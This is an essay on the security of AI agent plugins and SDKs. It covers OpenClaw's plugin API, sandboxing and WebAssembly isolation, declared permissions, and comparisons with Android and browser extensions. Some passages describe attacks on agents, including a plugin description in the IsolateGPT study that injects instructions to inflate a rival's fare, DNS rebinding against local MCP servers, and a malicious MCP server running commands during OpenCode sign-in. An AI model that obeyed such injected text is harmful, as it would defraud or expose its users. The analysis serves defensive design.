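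The migration gives the author cleaner code, and the user faster startup and perhaps fewer lost settings, but it does little to limit the plugin. `mutateConfigFile` provides a draft of the whole settings file, so the weather plugin's code can reach far more than its own entry. In the containment test, the narrower import path leaves *G* much the same, and *R* is unchanged because the plugin still runs inside the core's process.

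### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer who worked on very large code changes at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. It happens because a plugin author tries something, sees it work and moves on, and nothing in the working plugin shows which parts rely on behavior the SDK doesn't guarantee.

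Published plugins imported functions from OpenClaw's private modules, even though the maintainers had never offered those modules to outside developers. When beta versions of release 2026.10.5 dropped some of these functions, the plugins stopped loading, because JavaScript's module system won't run a module if any name it imports is missing. The maintainers restored the functions that published plugins used, marked them as deprecated and allowed their removal only after 15 January 2027.

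Another case involves two hooks that run before the core sends a prompt to the model. Each used to receive its own copy of the conversation, which a plugin could edit freely. To avoid copying long conversations, the core now gives them a shared version with frozen contents, and a plugin that edits a message's contents gets an error. In the migration guide's example, a plugin that edited the history to add instructions for the model now has to return them in a dedicated field, such as `prependContext`.

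The maintainers often can't find out which plugins depend on which parts of the SDK. Before removing three registration methods in October 2026, they searched the plugins on ClawHub and those bundled with OpenClaw and found no direct calls to the methods. They noted that their inventories were incomplete and that private plugins exist, so the search proved little about other plugins. Such a search also doesn't reliably show whether authors use the SDK's security functions well. It can find a plugin that imports the protected function for fetching web pages, but the same plugin may still call Node's unprotected one.

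### Why tightening costs so much

Hyrum's law causes trouble for any library, but especially for security fixes, because they usually take something away. For example, some Windows programs start through a wrapper script. If the SDK's helper for starting programs can't determine what the wrapper runs, it now rejects the command instead of passing it to the system shell. A shell treats certain characters as the start of a new command, so a careless plugin can let an outsider's "place name" run code. But plugins may have relied on the shell, so the maintainers kept it available through an option, `allowShellFallback: true`. An author whose plugin breaks can restore the old behaviour in one line, and authors in a hurry are perhaps less likely to check whether that is safe.

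An SDK that continues to support an old method can also preserve its weaknesses. A chat plugin can tell the core which tools the sender of a message may use. Under the old method, the plugin supplies these rules with the message, and the core applies them even if the operator changes the settings while the message is queued. The new method looks up the rules when the agent starts work on the message. OpenClaw's maintainers still accept the old method and have set no date for its removal. If an operator withdraws a tool from a sender and the chat plugin still uses the old method, the agent could still use that tool for a message already in the queue.

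The maintainers therefore have to choose between an immediate fix that breaks plugins and a slow one that leaves the gap open. They chose the immediate fix for the three changes to session handling. Plugins used to receive shared lists of running and queued work, which they could edit to register or cancel tasks. The core no longer provides these lists, and a plugin that asks for one gets an error containing the name of the missing feature.

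OpenClaw's policy aims to keep plugins working and doesn't give restrictions on plugins the same protection. In May, outside plugins could not register code that rewrites a tool's result before the model sees it. The documentation's explanation was that such code could alter highly trusted output. Now an installed plugin can register it if the user has explicitly enabled the plugin and its manifest declares the relevant agent runtimes. The change may be reasonable, since a native plugin could probably have interfered with the results anyway. But an operator who relied on the restriction had to reread the documentation to learn that it was gone.

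### A frozen contract

Some projects promise more. One is OntoCore, software for working with formal ontologies (structured vocabularies that computers can reason over). Its short, explicit plugin contract is a useful comparison, although OntoCore is not an AI agent. According to its *Plugin SDK 1.0 compatibility policy*, a plugin is a separate program that the host starts with a command in a fixed form and that replies in JSON, a common text format for data. The maintainers promise not to change the form of the command, the main parts of the manifest, the four existing actions or the names of the permissions during version 1.

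Minor releases of the SDK may add optional fields and new actions. Hosts released before a manifest field was added ignore it. A deprecated field stays for at least one minor release and is removed only in a new major version.

| | OpenClaw | OntoCore 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| What the promise covers | Documented modules, manifest fields, hooks and registration | Manifest shape, command form, four actions, permission names |
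| How plugins run | Native plugins inside the core's process | Separate processes |
| When something may disappear | After an announced period, in an ordinary release; some approved exceptions at once | Only in a new major version |
| Notice | Differs from case to case | At least one minor release |

OntoCore's maintainers can make this promise partly because it covers so little. A plugin that receives a command and prints JSON sees few of the host's internal details, so it has fewer of them to depend on in the way Hyrum's law describes. The policy excludes the stability of code that runs inside the host's own process, which is where most of OpenClaw's trouble arises. OpenClaw's SDK also covers chat channels, model accounts, approvals and conversation history, and freezing all of that would leave the project little room to change. A freeze also has a security drawback. If one of OntoCore's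 four actions turned out to have an unsafe design, the maintainers could add a safer one beside it, but under their own rules they could not remove the old one before version 2.

A frozen contract does not make a plugin safe. OntoCore's maintainers advise users to treat untrusted plugins as untrusted code, pin versions, review manifests and keep a way to roll back. They freeze the names of permissions such as `workspace.read`, so an old manifest keeps its meaning, but frozen names do not by themselves stop a plugin from reading more than it declared.

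### When developers expect too much

WonderLab's tutorial mistakes stability for protection, as many readers probably would. It opens by requiring that the core load, isolate and run extensions, and that a crashing extension must not take the core down. It later concludes that plugin crashes don't bring down the core, because the core uses a `try/catch` block to catch errors from each plugin's `register` call.

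The `try/catch` block exists, but it covers only the call to `register`. Suppose the weather plugin registers successfully and starts a timer that fetches a forecast every hour. The block can't catch an error that the timer's code throws later, and Node by default ends the whole process when an error goes uncaught. A plugin stuck in an endless loop throws no error and prevents the Gateway from doing anything else. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a bug in a native plugin can crash the Gateway. A developer who trusted the tutorial might install an experimental plugin on a Gateway that other people depend on.

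The tutorial also calls the `api` object a "permission token" and says that extensions cannot directly manipulate the core's internal state. But a native plugin can bypass the object, so it is not a token in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

WonderLab seems to have read the code closely, and its tutorial correctly describes the checks on file ownership and on paths that lead outside the plugin's folder. But the tutorial wrongly concludes that the core is safe from the plugin because it catches a particular failure. OpenClaw's talk of boundaries and capabilities does little to discourage that conclusion.

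### Flaws that arrive with the kit

A plugin author can also inherit a mistake from an SDK while using it as intended. Many MCP servers are built on the protocol's official TypeScript and Python SDKs. In December 2025, the maintainers of both published advisories saying that their SDKs did not enable protection against DNS rebinding by default.

The attack begins when the user opens a malicious web page. Browsers let a page's script exchange data freely only with the site it came from, and they identify the site by name. The attacker points the name at their own server, then switches it to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the script call the tools of an MCP server running on the user's machine. Each request includes the site's name, so a server can stop the attack by refusing requests with names it doesn't recognise.

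Both kits contained such a check, but developers had to switch it on. Servers were vulnerable if they accepted web requests on the user's own machine without a login and used the TypeScript kit before version 1.24.0 or the Python kit before 1.23.0. Local servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output were not affected. In the fixed versions, the kits' standard setup functions switch the check on for servers that listen only on the local machine. Developers who assemble their own web server around the kit still have to add it.

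An author who had never heard of DNS rebinding could therefore publish a vulnerable server by following the ordinary instructions. The fix also reaches users slowly, because an MCP server, unlike an OpenClaw native plugin, includes its own copy of the SDK. Its author has to upgrade the SDK and release a new version, and each user has to install that version, so an abandoned server keeps the old default.

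OpenClaw's maintainers suggest copying code out of the SDK as one way to replace a private function. The copy protects the plugin if the SDK removes the original, but the plugin loses the advantage of receiving the core's fixes. This hardly matters for a function that formats text. If the function decides whether an address or a file path is safe, however, the plugin's author becomes responsible for tracking its security fixes.

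### What an author may assume and what an author must check

A plugin author can assume that a documented public function will keep its name, arguments and meaning until the announced period ends, unless OpenClaw's maintainers approve an exception. When a call to one of the new awaited functions returns successfully, the author can also assume that the core has saved the change.

Plugin authors can easily miss warnings about old functions. For the database functions, the core warns when a plugin calls an old function, not when it imports one, and only once for each method while the Gateway runs. A plugin may therefore load without warnings but contain old calls in features that its author didn't try. When users trigger the warnings, they appear on the users' Gateways, where the author can't see them. Authors therefore have to run every feature against a new release, preferably while it is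 in beta.

Developers also need to run the same test on the oldest version of OpenClaw that their plugin claims to support. The official Discord plugin still supports 2026.9.2, so it uses newer SDK functions where they exist and its own substitutes where they don't. The maintainers will remove the substitutes only when the plugin no longer claims to support that version. If an import has no type declarations, the module is probably private, and developers can check the list of public modules to be sure.

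If a write fails and its outcome is unknown, the plugin author should not retry it or fall back on the old function, because the first attempt may have succeeded. OpenClaw's migration guide gives this rule for several kinds of data.

The author also has to check permissions at the right moment. Many of the new functions gather information in advance, such as where to send a request for the user's approval, but according to the guide, this information does not authorise anything. The user may close the session or withdraw access between the lookup and the action, so the plugin should use the core's own check immediately before it acts.

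## What changes when a plugin runs outside the core's process?

An SDK's designers can't shrink *R*, everything a plugin's code can reach, without changing where the code runs. Suppose the weather plugin needs only the name of a town, a connection to one forecast service and that service's key. The core also has the model provider's key, which is in its environment (the named values the operating system gives a program when it starts), and the user's chat tokens, which are in a file in the home directory.

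A plugin can run inside the core's process or as a child process, a separate program that the core starts. The operator can confine the child process in an operating-system sandbox. The plugin's author can instead compile it to WebAssembly, which runs in a restricted runtime, or run it on a remote server. A plugin that can't call the core's functions directly sends its requests to a host broker, the part of the core that allows or refuses them.

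The table assumes ordinary settings and no flaws in the software that confines the plugin.

| | In the core's process | Child process | Child process in a sandbox | WebAssembly module | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core's memory | Yes | Not directly | No | No | No |
| Environment secrets | All | All, unless the core passes a clean set | Those the operator passes | Those the host passes | None |
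| Home directory | Yes | Yes | Folders the operator shares | Folders the host opens | No |
| Network | Any address | Any address | Addresses the operator permits | Only through the host's functions | The server's own connections |
| What the broker checks | SDK calls, which the plugin can avoid | Messages to the core, which the plugin need not send | Requests for the core's services | Every call to a host function | Every message from the server |
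| What remains exposed | Everything the core has | The user's files and accounts | Shared folders, permitted addresses, the kernel | Data the host passes in, the runtime | Data the core sends |

### A child process keeps the user's rights

A child process has its own memory, so the weather plugin can't replace the core's network function the way a native plugin can. If the plugin crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, the core can keep working and restart it. When the user removes the plugin, the core can end the process, and the operating system then closes the process's files and connections.

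All this protects against a careless plugin author but does little to limit a hostile one, because the child process, like a local MCP server, runs under the core's user account. It can read the chat token file and the user's documents and send both to any server without asking the broker. By default it also receives a copy of the core's environment, which includes the model key. It may get back into the core's process by adding a native plugin to the core's settings, which the core would load the next time it started.

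Cortex loads native plugins into the core's process, where they stay until the program shuts down, and starts the others as child processes with a command from the manifest. The developers call the second kind "process-isolated", but in their SDK documentation they describe no limits on the child's access to files, the network or its environment, and they report no test against a hostile plugin. The name might reasonably lead a user to choose this kind for an author they don't trust, but they should assume it means only that the plugin runs in a separate process.

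The plugins of Tyk AI Studio, a gateway that controls which models and tools a company's programs may use, are also separate programs. From version 2.3.0 they don't inherit the host's environment, so an administrator has to list each variable that plugins may read. A plugin that accidentally leaks its environment, for example in a crash report, therefore no longer leaks the host's keys. The host also refuses calls to its services outside the scopes an administrator has approved.

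Tyk's developers describe no limits on the files a plugin may open or the addresses it may contact, and their SDK guide reports no security test. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables that other programs under the same account started with, so a hostile plugin might still find the host's secrets unless the administrator runs the plugin under a separate account. The scopes govern only what the plugin asks the host to do, which is part of *G*. Plugins that handle model requests also receive the full text of each request from the host, so they could copy conversations without exceeding their scopes.

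Starting child processes creates a further problem because someone has to choose the command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, researchers at the security firm OX Security examined GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users supply the command for starting a local MCP server. The tool ran any command they entered, even when no MCP server started. OX traced this to the protocol's official code. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or refuse the change to the settings file.

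Anthropic's answer makes sense on a personal computer, where the person who enters the command already controls the machine. It works less well for a web service, where that person may be a stranger and the command runs with the permissions of the service's account. OX's researchers also argued that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in the official kit.

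### What an operating-system sandbox takes away

A sandbox removes rights that the child process would otherwise have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common measures for MCP servers: filtering system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel), making the file system read-only, blocking addresses with a firewall, and running the server in a container with few privileges.

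The weather plugin's sandbox could contain one folder for saved forecasts, the forecast service's key and a connection to its address. If the plugin tried to open the chat token file, the kernel would refuse, whichever function the plugin used. This is close to what Anderson's panel wanted from a reference monitor, because the plugin can't avoid the check by ignoring the SDK. *R* is now roughly what the plugin needs, and the broker's checks begin to matter.

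The operator can go further and keep even the forecast key from the plugin. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes its own security system for agents, reviews several existing sandboxes. One of them, nono, can do this with a proxy outside the sandbox. The plugin sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who hijacks the plugin can use the key while controlling the plugin, but can't copy it and use it elsewhere. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, another of the tools, restricts files and network access without a container, and E2B runs code in isolated cloud environments.

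A sandbox's protection depends on its settings. If an operator shares the whole home directory with the container, perhaps because a plugin kept failing without it, the plugin can read the chat tokens again. A hostile plugin could also send stolen data to a permitted address if the plugin's author can read what arrives there.

Containers also share the host machine's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, rejects containers for highly untrusted code for this reason. A virtual machine is harder to escape because it has its own kernel. Anthropic advises Claude Code users who work with untrusted content to run scripts and tool calls in virtual machines.

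Another decision is how many plugins share a sandbox. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes a sandbox for each skill, one for a whole session, and one for each level of trust. If the weather plugin and a mail plugin share a sandbox, the kernel protects the rest of the machine from both, but the weather plugin may be able to read the mail plugin's token. Separate sandboxes prevent this, but they use more memory and take longer to set up.

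AgentKernel criticizes existing sandboxes for mostly treating everything inside them alike. It works out a list of permitted actions for each tool call, taking into account where the input came from and whether untrusted text has affected the agent's memory. This could stop a plugin from using mail access that it needed only for an earlier task. But rules that change with every call are harder for a person to examine, and a reference monitor has to be simple enough to verify.

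### WebAssembly starts from no access

A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and cannot access anything outside it. It can open a file or a connection only if the host program supplies a function for that purpose. The module therefore starts with no rights, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, whereas a child process starts with all the user's rights and the operator has to remove them.

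The host could give the weather module only the forecast function from the containment test and contact the forecast service itself, so the module would need neither a key nor a network connection. The module can even run inside the core's process and still be unable to read the core's memory, because the runtime checks each memory access. The core still has to limit the module's running time, since an endless loop could block everything else.

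*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) uses this design for short programs that a model writes to call web services. Every side effect goes through the program's one function for reaching the outside. The runtime also records which writes have finished. If it reruns a program after an error, it returns the earlier result of a finished write instead of repeating the write, so a booking program that fails halfway doesn't book the same room twice.

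Astrid, an agent runtime, applies the idea to plugins. It loads WebAssembly plugins through Extism, which runs such modules, and puts a "security gate" in front of the functions that the host supplies. It runs plugins that are MCP servers as separate processes, with sandbox profiles from the operating system. Each plugin receives a data store that the host has already tied to the plugin's id, so it can't open another plugin's data.

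These are the developers' claims, and Astrid's documentation reports no attack test. The security gate is a Rust trait, meaning an interface that other code has to implement, so the requests it blocks depend on the implementation the operator uses. An implementation that approved every request would satisfy the trait but provide no protection.

*Type-Checked Compliance* goes further and describes WebAssembly's sandbox as "mathematically secure". This is too strong for a whole system, because the trusted computing base also includes the runtime, an ordinary program that may have bugs, and the host's functions. A host function that reads any file by name would let a plugin read the chat tokens without breaking any of WebAssembly's rules.

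WebAssembly also works only for plugins that can run in it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes SandScope, a tool that runs MCP servers to examine their behaviour before anyone adopts them. For servers that work as WebAssembly modules, SandScope passes in selected environment variables, opens one data folder and by default denies or supervises network access. It runs other servers as native programs. *MCP-SandboxScan* warns that native execution alone doesn't contain an untrusted server, and recommends adding a sandbox such as Docker or Bubblewrap.

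### Remote servers and interface widgets

If the weather plugin runs on its author's server, the core sends it the name of a town and receives a forecast. As long as the core handles the replies safely, the author's code has no access to the user's files, environment or local network. This makes it much harder for a hostile author to steal the chat tokens than if the plugin ran as a child process.

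In return, the user gives up some control over their data and the plugin's code. The plugin's author sees everything the core sends, can keep it, and can change the server's code at any time without issuing an update that the user could inspect. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, notes that a plugin's server code has no network restrictions except those its host imposes. A forecast request contains little of interest, but a plugin that summarises documents has to receive the documents.

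OpenAI confines the part of a plugin that appears in the user's browser. A plugin may include a widget, such as a small weather map, which runs in a frame that the browser isolates from the surrounding page. The browser also applies a content security policy, which lists the addresses the frame may contact. The widget can't read the clipboard or open the browser's own pop-up messages.

The widget also can't contain other frames unless its author names the permitted addresses. If the author embeds a page from the plugin's own website, that page has its own policy, and the widget's list doesn't restrict what the page contacts. The weather map might therefore have a strict policy while a page inside it sends data to several other companies. OpenAI tells developers to include such pages in their security review.

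The frame protects the user's browser from the widget's code. It doesn't affect the plugin's server, which may already have received the same information through a tool call. In the guide, OpenAI reports no test of the frame, although browsers have long used the same mechanism to separate websites.

### What the standards require

Neither MCP nor the agent skills format determines where an extension runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares both with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and shut down in April 2024. The paper rates each on nine points, including where the code runs, how well the system isolates it and what it can access.

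| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | On a remote server or the user's machine | In a managed environment or on the user's machine |
| Isolation from the user's machine | Follows from running elsewhere | For local servers, only if the client adds it | Depends on the agent; optional in Claude Code |
| What limits its reach | The endpoints in the manifest | Typed requests, but no limits on what the server itself opens | The agent's prompts and tool lists, if it has any |
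| Review before publication | Compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory in the main marketplaces |

Li and colleagues found that MCP doesn't require a client to isolate local servers, which inherit the user's privileges. A server has to declare its tools and their arguments to show which requests a client can make, but the declaration doesn't cover the files the server opens or the addresses it contacts while it answers. In terms of the containment test, MCP describes *G* in some detail but doesn't limit *R*.

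Agent skills vary even more. The same skill folder runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's Claude API, but Claude Code by default runs its scripts on the user's machine with the user's rights. Claude Code now has optional modes that limit file and network access. Testing a skill in one environment therefore shows little about the damage it could do in the other. The model can't be relied on to detect the damage either, because a script's output enters its context but the code never does.

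Li and colleagues based their ratings on specifications, documentation and public reports, not on attacks of their own, so their table compares what each design requires. They gave ChatGPT plugins the best mark on every security point. That security came with a narrow range of uses, since a plugin could only offer calls to a remote service. They list this restriction among the reasons why few developers and users adopted the plugins.

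### IsolateGPT

Even when every plugin runs on a remote server, the plugins still share the model's input. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) studied systems such as ChatGPT, which then placed several plugins' descriptions in the same input. They considered this unsafe because one plugin's text could change how the model used another, even if the two programs never communicated directly.

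Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with two invented ride-booking services. The user asks for the cheaper ride, and the hostile service's description tells the model to add 10 dollars to the other service's fare. The model did so in a conventional system they built for comparison. No operating-system sandbox would have prevented the attack, because it needed no access to files or the network.

IsolateGPT gives each plugin its own process and its own instance of the model. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which plugin should handle it, and passes on the data the plugin needs if the user agrees. The operating system limits each plugin's system calls, memory and computing time, and the plugin may contact only its own internet domain. The ride-booking attack failed because the hostile text reached only the model of the service it came from, and a separate model compared the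 fares.

Plugins in IsolateGPT can cooperate only through the hub. If the mail plugin needs a file, it asks the hub for a function and learns only the form that a request must take, not which plugin will answer. Ordinary code handles these messages, so a language model can't be manipulated into sending one directly. The hub also compares the request with its own plan for the user's task and shows a warning if the plan doesn't include the request.

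Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, including 544 they had added to an existing collection. In the conventional system, 20.2 per cent succeeded. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission in 7.6 per cent of the attacks, always with a warning. The researchers assumed that users would refuse, which would stop these attacks, but didn't test whether they would. Users who see many such dialogs may stop reading them, and if everyone clicked "allow", up to 7.6 per cent of the attacks could proceed. The study didn't cover attacks within a single plugin, such as an email that misleads the mail plugin's own model.

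The isolation also slowed the system down. The reported overhead was under 30 per cent for about three-quarters of 103 queries, but 42 of those queries used no plugin. Queries that used several plugins took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, and those in which plugins cooperated took 49 instead of 25. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. The speed test granted every permission automatically, so the measured times leave out the time a person would spend deciding.

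Almost all the extra time for queries with several plugins went into planning and memory, as the hub and each plugin's model worked out what to do and which earlier information they needed. The process boundary itself added little. The test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and started every plugin afresh each time, so newer models and reuse of running plugins should reduce the delay, but giving each plugin its own model will still add some.

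Checks without extra models take far less time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measures several ways to authorise each tool call in an agent that uses MCP. The test ran a small job, one file read and one file write, 1,000 times under each method. The job took about 2.3 milliseconds without checks, and most methods added between 0.03 and 0.31 milliseconds. The slowest, ChainCaps, added 7 to 8 milliseconds because it applied its policy inside the tool server.

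These figures measure the time added by authorising calls, since the job ran in the same isolated environment with and without the checks. The researchers also tested that environment for an outside connection 151 times and found it blocked every time. Since a model takes seconds to answer, the added time gives a core's developers little reason to omit ordinary checks.

### The broker can act for the wrong party

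Isolation concentrates risk in the broker, which has the access that the plugin lacks. The broker can become a "confused deputy", a program that another party tricks into misusing its own authority. For example, even if the weather plugin runs in a perfect sandbox, it can read pages inside the user's company network if the broker will fetch any web page for it. This is a case of server-side request forgery, which Proxyline guards against.

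The broker therefore has to check each request against the plugin's permissions, not the broker's own. It also has to identify which plugin sent the request. If it relied on a name in the message, the weather plugin could write "mail" there and receive the mail plugin's data. The broker can prevent this by giving each plugin its own connection and identifying the plugin by that connection. Astrid's data stores work on a similar principle. A plugin never names the store, so it can't name the wrong one. IsolateGPT's hub issues temporary identifiers, partly to stop a plugin from claiming a collaboration that the hub never arranged.

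A company can write a plugin for Tyk's gateway that checks a caller's login and identifies which registered app the caller belongs to. The gateway then gives the request that app's access. The plugin can also report the individual user and the agent acting for them, but the gateway uses those details only for its records. If the plugin returns the wrong app, or one with broader access than the user should have, the request still gets that app's access.

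The gateway refuses a login without a valid app. If none of the login plugins for an address can load, it returns an error instead of falling back to ordinary app keys, so crashing those plugins would lock people out rather than give an attacker access.

Tyk's developers chose differently for plugins that edit the headers of a streamed response, which are the lines of information sent before the text. If the plugin takes more than two seconds, the gateway sends the original headers. This keeps a slow plugin from holding up the conversation, but if a company uses the plugin to remove confidential headers, the same delay would let them through.

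A broker must also treat every message from a plugin as hostile, even if the plugin's author is honest, because an attacker may have hijacked the plugin. The message may be enormous, in the wrong format or a repeat of an earlier one. Tyk limits messages to 64 megabytes by default, and IsolateGPT drops any that don't match the agreed format. Format checks work well for dates and numbers but do much less for free text, since a correctly formatted forecast can still contain an instruction for the model.

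### The OpenCode flaw

In the autumn of 2026, a flaw in OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, let remote servers bypass their isolation. Researchers at Pillar Security found that a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's computer, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. The flaw affected Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux. The attack began when the developer started to sign in to the server, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026).

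During a sign-in, the server supplies a web address for the agent to open. OpenCode passed this address through a command shell without properly separating it from the rest of the command, so the shell could run part of the address as a command. The server had no access to the computer until OpenCode's code for handling the address provided it, and *R* grew from the data the server received to nearly everything in the developer's account.

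Pillar reported the flaw privately at the end of August. About a month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of dangers it tries to defend against. It still fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. A copy of OpenCode's security policy on a third-party code host takes the same position on MCP servers. It also says that the agent's permission prompts are not a sandbox and advises users who need isolation to run OpenCode in a container or virtual machine.

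Anomaly's position is reasonable for local MCP servers because the user has already agreed to run the code, which is also the reason OpenClaw's maintainers give about native plugins. But someone who connects to a remote server has agreed to send it requests and read its answers, not to run its code, and many people would choose a remote server for that reason. A policy that puts both kinds of server outside the threat model ignores a real boundary.

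The mistake was not new. A year earlier, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) had described weaknesses in how many MCP clients handled sign-in and shown that a malicious server could run a program on the computer of someone using Claude Code. The lesson for developers is to start programs with a fixed command and separate arguments, as Pillar recommends, so that no shell interprets text from outside.

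Anomaly released its fix without a security advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Pillar, which rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, warned that automated scanners therefore won't flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Companies that use OpenCode on Windows have to check the version number themselves.

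## Do declared permissions make plugins safer?

A host broker can check a plugin's requests only against a list of what that plugin may do. The plugin's author usually writes this list in the manifest, naming the files, addresses or services the plugin needs. These are the plugin's declared permissions.

The core can show a plugin's permission list to users, who may decide against a weather plugin that requests access to their contacts. A reviewer can compare the list with the code and question anything that doesn't match. The core or the operating system can also block any access that isn't on the list. Only this blocking limits what the code can do, and some plugin systems block much less than a reader of the list would expect.

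### One manifest, with and without enforcement

Suppose the weather plugin comes with this manifest:

```json
{
  "id": "weather",
  "permissions": {
    "network": ["api.forecast.example"],
    "files": ["./saved-forecasts"]
  }
}
```

The list is accurate for the first version. Then an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes an update that also opens `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, where many users keep a key for logging in to other computers. The attacker does not change the manifest.

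If the host enforces the list, the core turns it into sandbox rules before starting the plugin. When the plugin tries to open the key file, the operating system finds no rule that allows this and returns an error. The plugin can still fetch and save forecasts. The refusal may also appear in a log, where the user could notice the attack.

If the host doesn't enforce the list, the core reads the same manifest and shows the user the same two permissions, but then loads the code with all the rights of the user's account. The plugin can open the key file without the core detecting it. The user may be worse off than with no list, since anyone who read it would reasonably think the key was safe.

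The attacker could instead have added the key file to the manifest. An enforcing host would then let the plugin read the file if the user accepted the change. Enforcement limits a plugin to the permissions it declares, but someone still has to judge whether those permissions are reasonable.

### Checks that cover only the SDK

FreeSDN, a program for managing devices across an organisation's sites, enforces part of its permission list. Its plugins run inside its own process and can add tools for an AI service. FreeSDN's *Plugin Security Model* describes two checks on each SDK call. The host refuses the call if the plugin's manifest doesn't declare the permission. If a logged-in user's request led to the call, the host also refuses it if that user lacks the equivalent right. A plugin with permission to register devices can't register one for a user who may only view them, which prevents one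 kind of confused deputy problem. Scheduled jobs have no logged-in user, so the plugin can use every permission it declared.

FreeSDN also blocks Python's modules for files, processes and network connections, but only while the plugin's code is loading. The plugin can use them afterwards.

| What the plugin does | FreeSDN's response |
|---|---|
| Calls an SDK function without declaring the permission | Refuses |
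| Calls a declared function for a user who lacks the right | Refuses |
| Imports a network module while loading | Refuses |
| Opens a file or reads the host's environment variables after loading | None |
| Sends its own commands to the database through a connection the host gave it | None |

The last row matters because FreeSDN relies on its SDK to keep one organisation's data from another, and a plugin that writes its own database commands can bypass that separation. The developers state this openly and call their approach a "cooperative trusted-author model". They tell operators who install a plugin from outside the signed marketplace to read its source code first and confirm that it declares only the permissions it needs. In FreeSDN, the permission list helps reviewers and catches mistakes in SDK calls, but it doesn't stop a hostile plugin author.

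AgentUp, a framework for building agents, leaves more of the permission checking to plugin authors. It uses scopes, which are strings such as `files:read` that describe what a user may do. AgentUp's *Plugin Security and Scopes Guide* tells plugin authors to check the user's scopes in their own code before carrying out an operation. An author may omit this check through carelessness or malice. The guide's sample function for checking administrator rights is a placeholder that always returns "true", so a plugin that uses it unchanged approves every user.

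The guide is undated, and its developers warn that it may be out of date. They list automatic scope checks by the framework as planned, but elsewhere they write that enforcement already works and that the model doesn't see a plugin's tools if the user lacks the required scope. Hiding a tool restricts who can use the plugin, but not which files the plugin's code opens once somebody calls it.

### Android apps

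A permission check has to run outside the app it restricts, as Android's design shows. Each Android app contains a copy of Android's programming library, which runs with the app's own rights. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, explain that a check in this library would be unreliable because an app can bypass it and send its request straight to the system process. Android therefore enforces permissions in the system process, which the app cannot alter. For internet access, the operating system's kernel does the checking, so even an app with its own compiled code can't open a connection without permission.

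The researchers built a tool called Stowaway to check whether developers declared only the permissions their apps needed. It finds the system functions an app uses and works out which permissions those functions require. The researchers checked its results by hand on 40 apps and ran it automatically on another 900. It found unnecessary permissions in 323 of the 900, or 35.8 per cent. In the manual check, about 7 per cent of the permissions it reported as unnecessary turned out to be needed.

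Among the overprivileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56 per cent had only one unnecessary permission. Developers often seemed confused about which permissions they needed. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for 78 functions, while the researchers found 1,259 functions that required a permission. Some developers copied wrong advice from message boards. Others requested the camera permission although their app only opened the phone's camera app, which already has it.

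Android also gave developers a reason to request extra permissions at the start, because an app stopped receiving automatic updates if its new version needed more. Felt and colleagues still concluded that most developers were trying to request the minimum. Their study shows how accurately ordinary developers listed the permissions their apps needed, but it does not measure how many attacks the permissions stopped.

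### Browser extensions

In 2010, Firefox ran extensions with the user's full privileges, so an extension could read and write any file and start other programs, much as a native OpenClaw plugin can today. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) focuses mainly on the risk that a malicious website could use a well-meaning developer's mistakes to take over an extension.

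"Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities" examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88 per cent needed less access than they had. But 76 per cent used more powerful functions than their tasks required, which made it hard to remove the extra access. If an extension saves one setting through a function that can write any file, its permission list has to include writing any file. The paper therefore proposed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome.

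Chrome divides an extension into parts. Content scripts read and change web pages but have few rights of their own. The core extension runs in a separate process, holds the permissions the developer declared, and doesn't interact with pages directly. Chrome also uses a mechanism called isolated worlds to keep a content script's variables and functions separate from those of the page.

For *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 random ones for mistakes that a website or someone on the same network could exploit. They built attacks to confirm the mistakes were real. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions.

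Isolated worlds worked best. Only three extensions had a vulnerable content script. Splitting the extension into parts would have helped less if isolated worlds had failed. The researchers examined 61 extensions with sound content scripts and considered what an attacker could do if they controlled the script anyway. In 38 per cent, the attacker could have used some of the core extension's permissions by sending it messages. AdBlock's content script, for example, could name a function for the core extension to run, including the one that runs any code it receives. An AI agent's broker could easily make the same mistake.

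Permissions reduced the damage in about half of the 27 extensions that had a flaw in the core extension. Without permissions, each would have given an attacker all the browser's privileges. With them, 44 per cent still exposed the pages of every website, while the others exposed only certain sites, some private data or nothing. Permission lists did not help to find these extensions, because their developers asked for no more permissions than other developers did.

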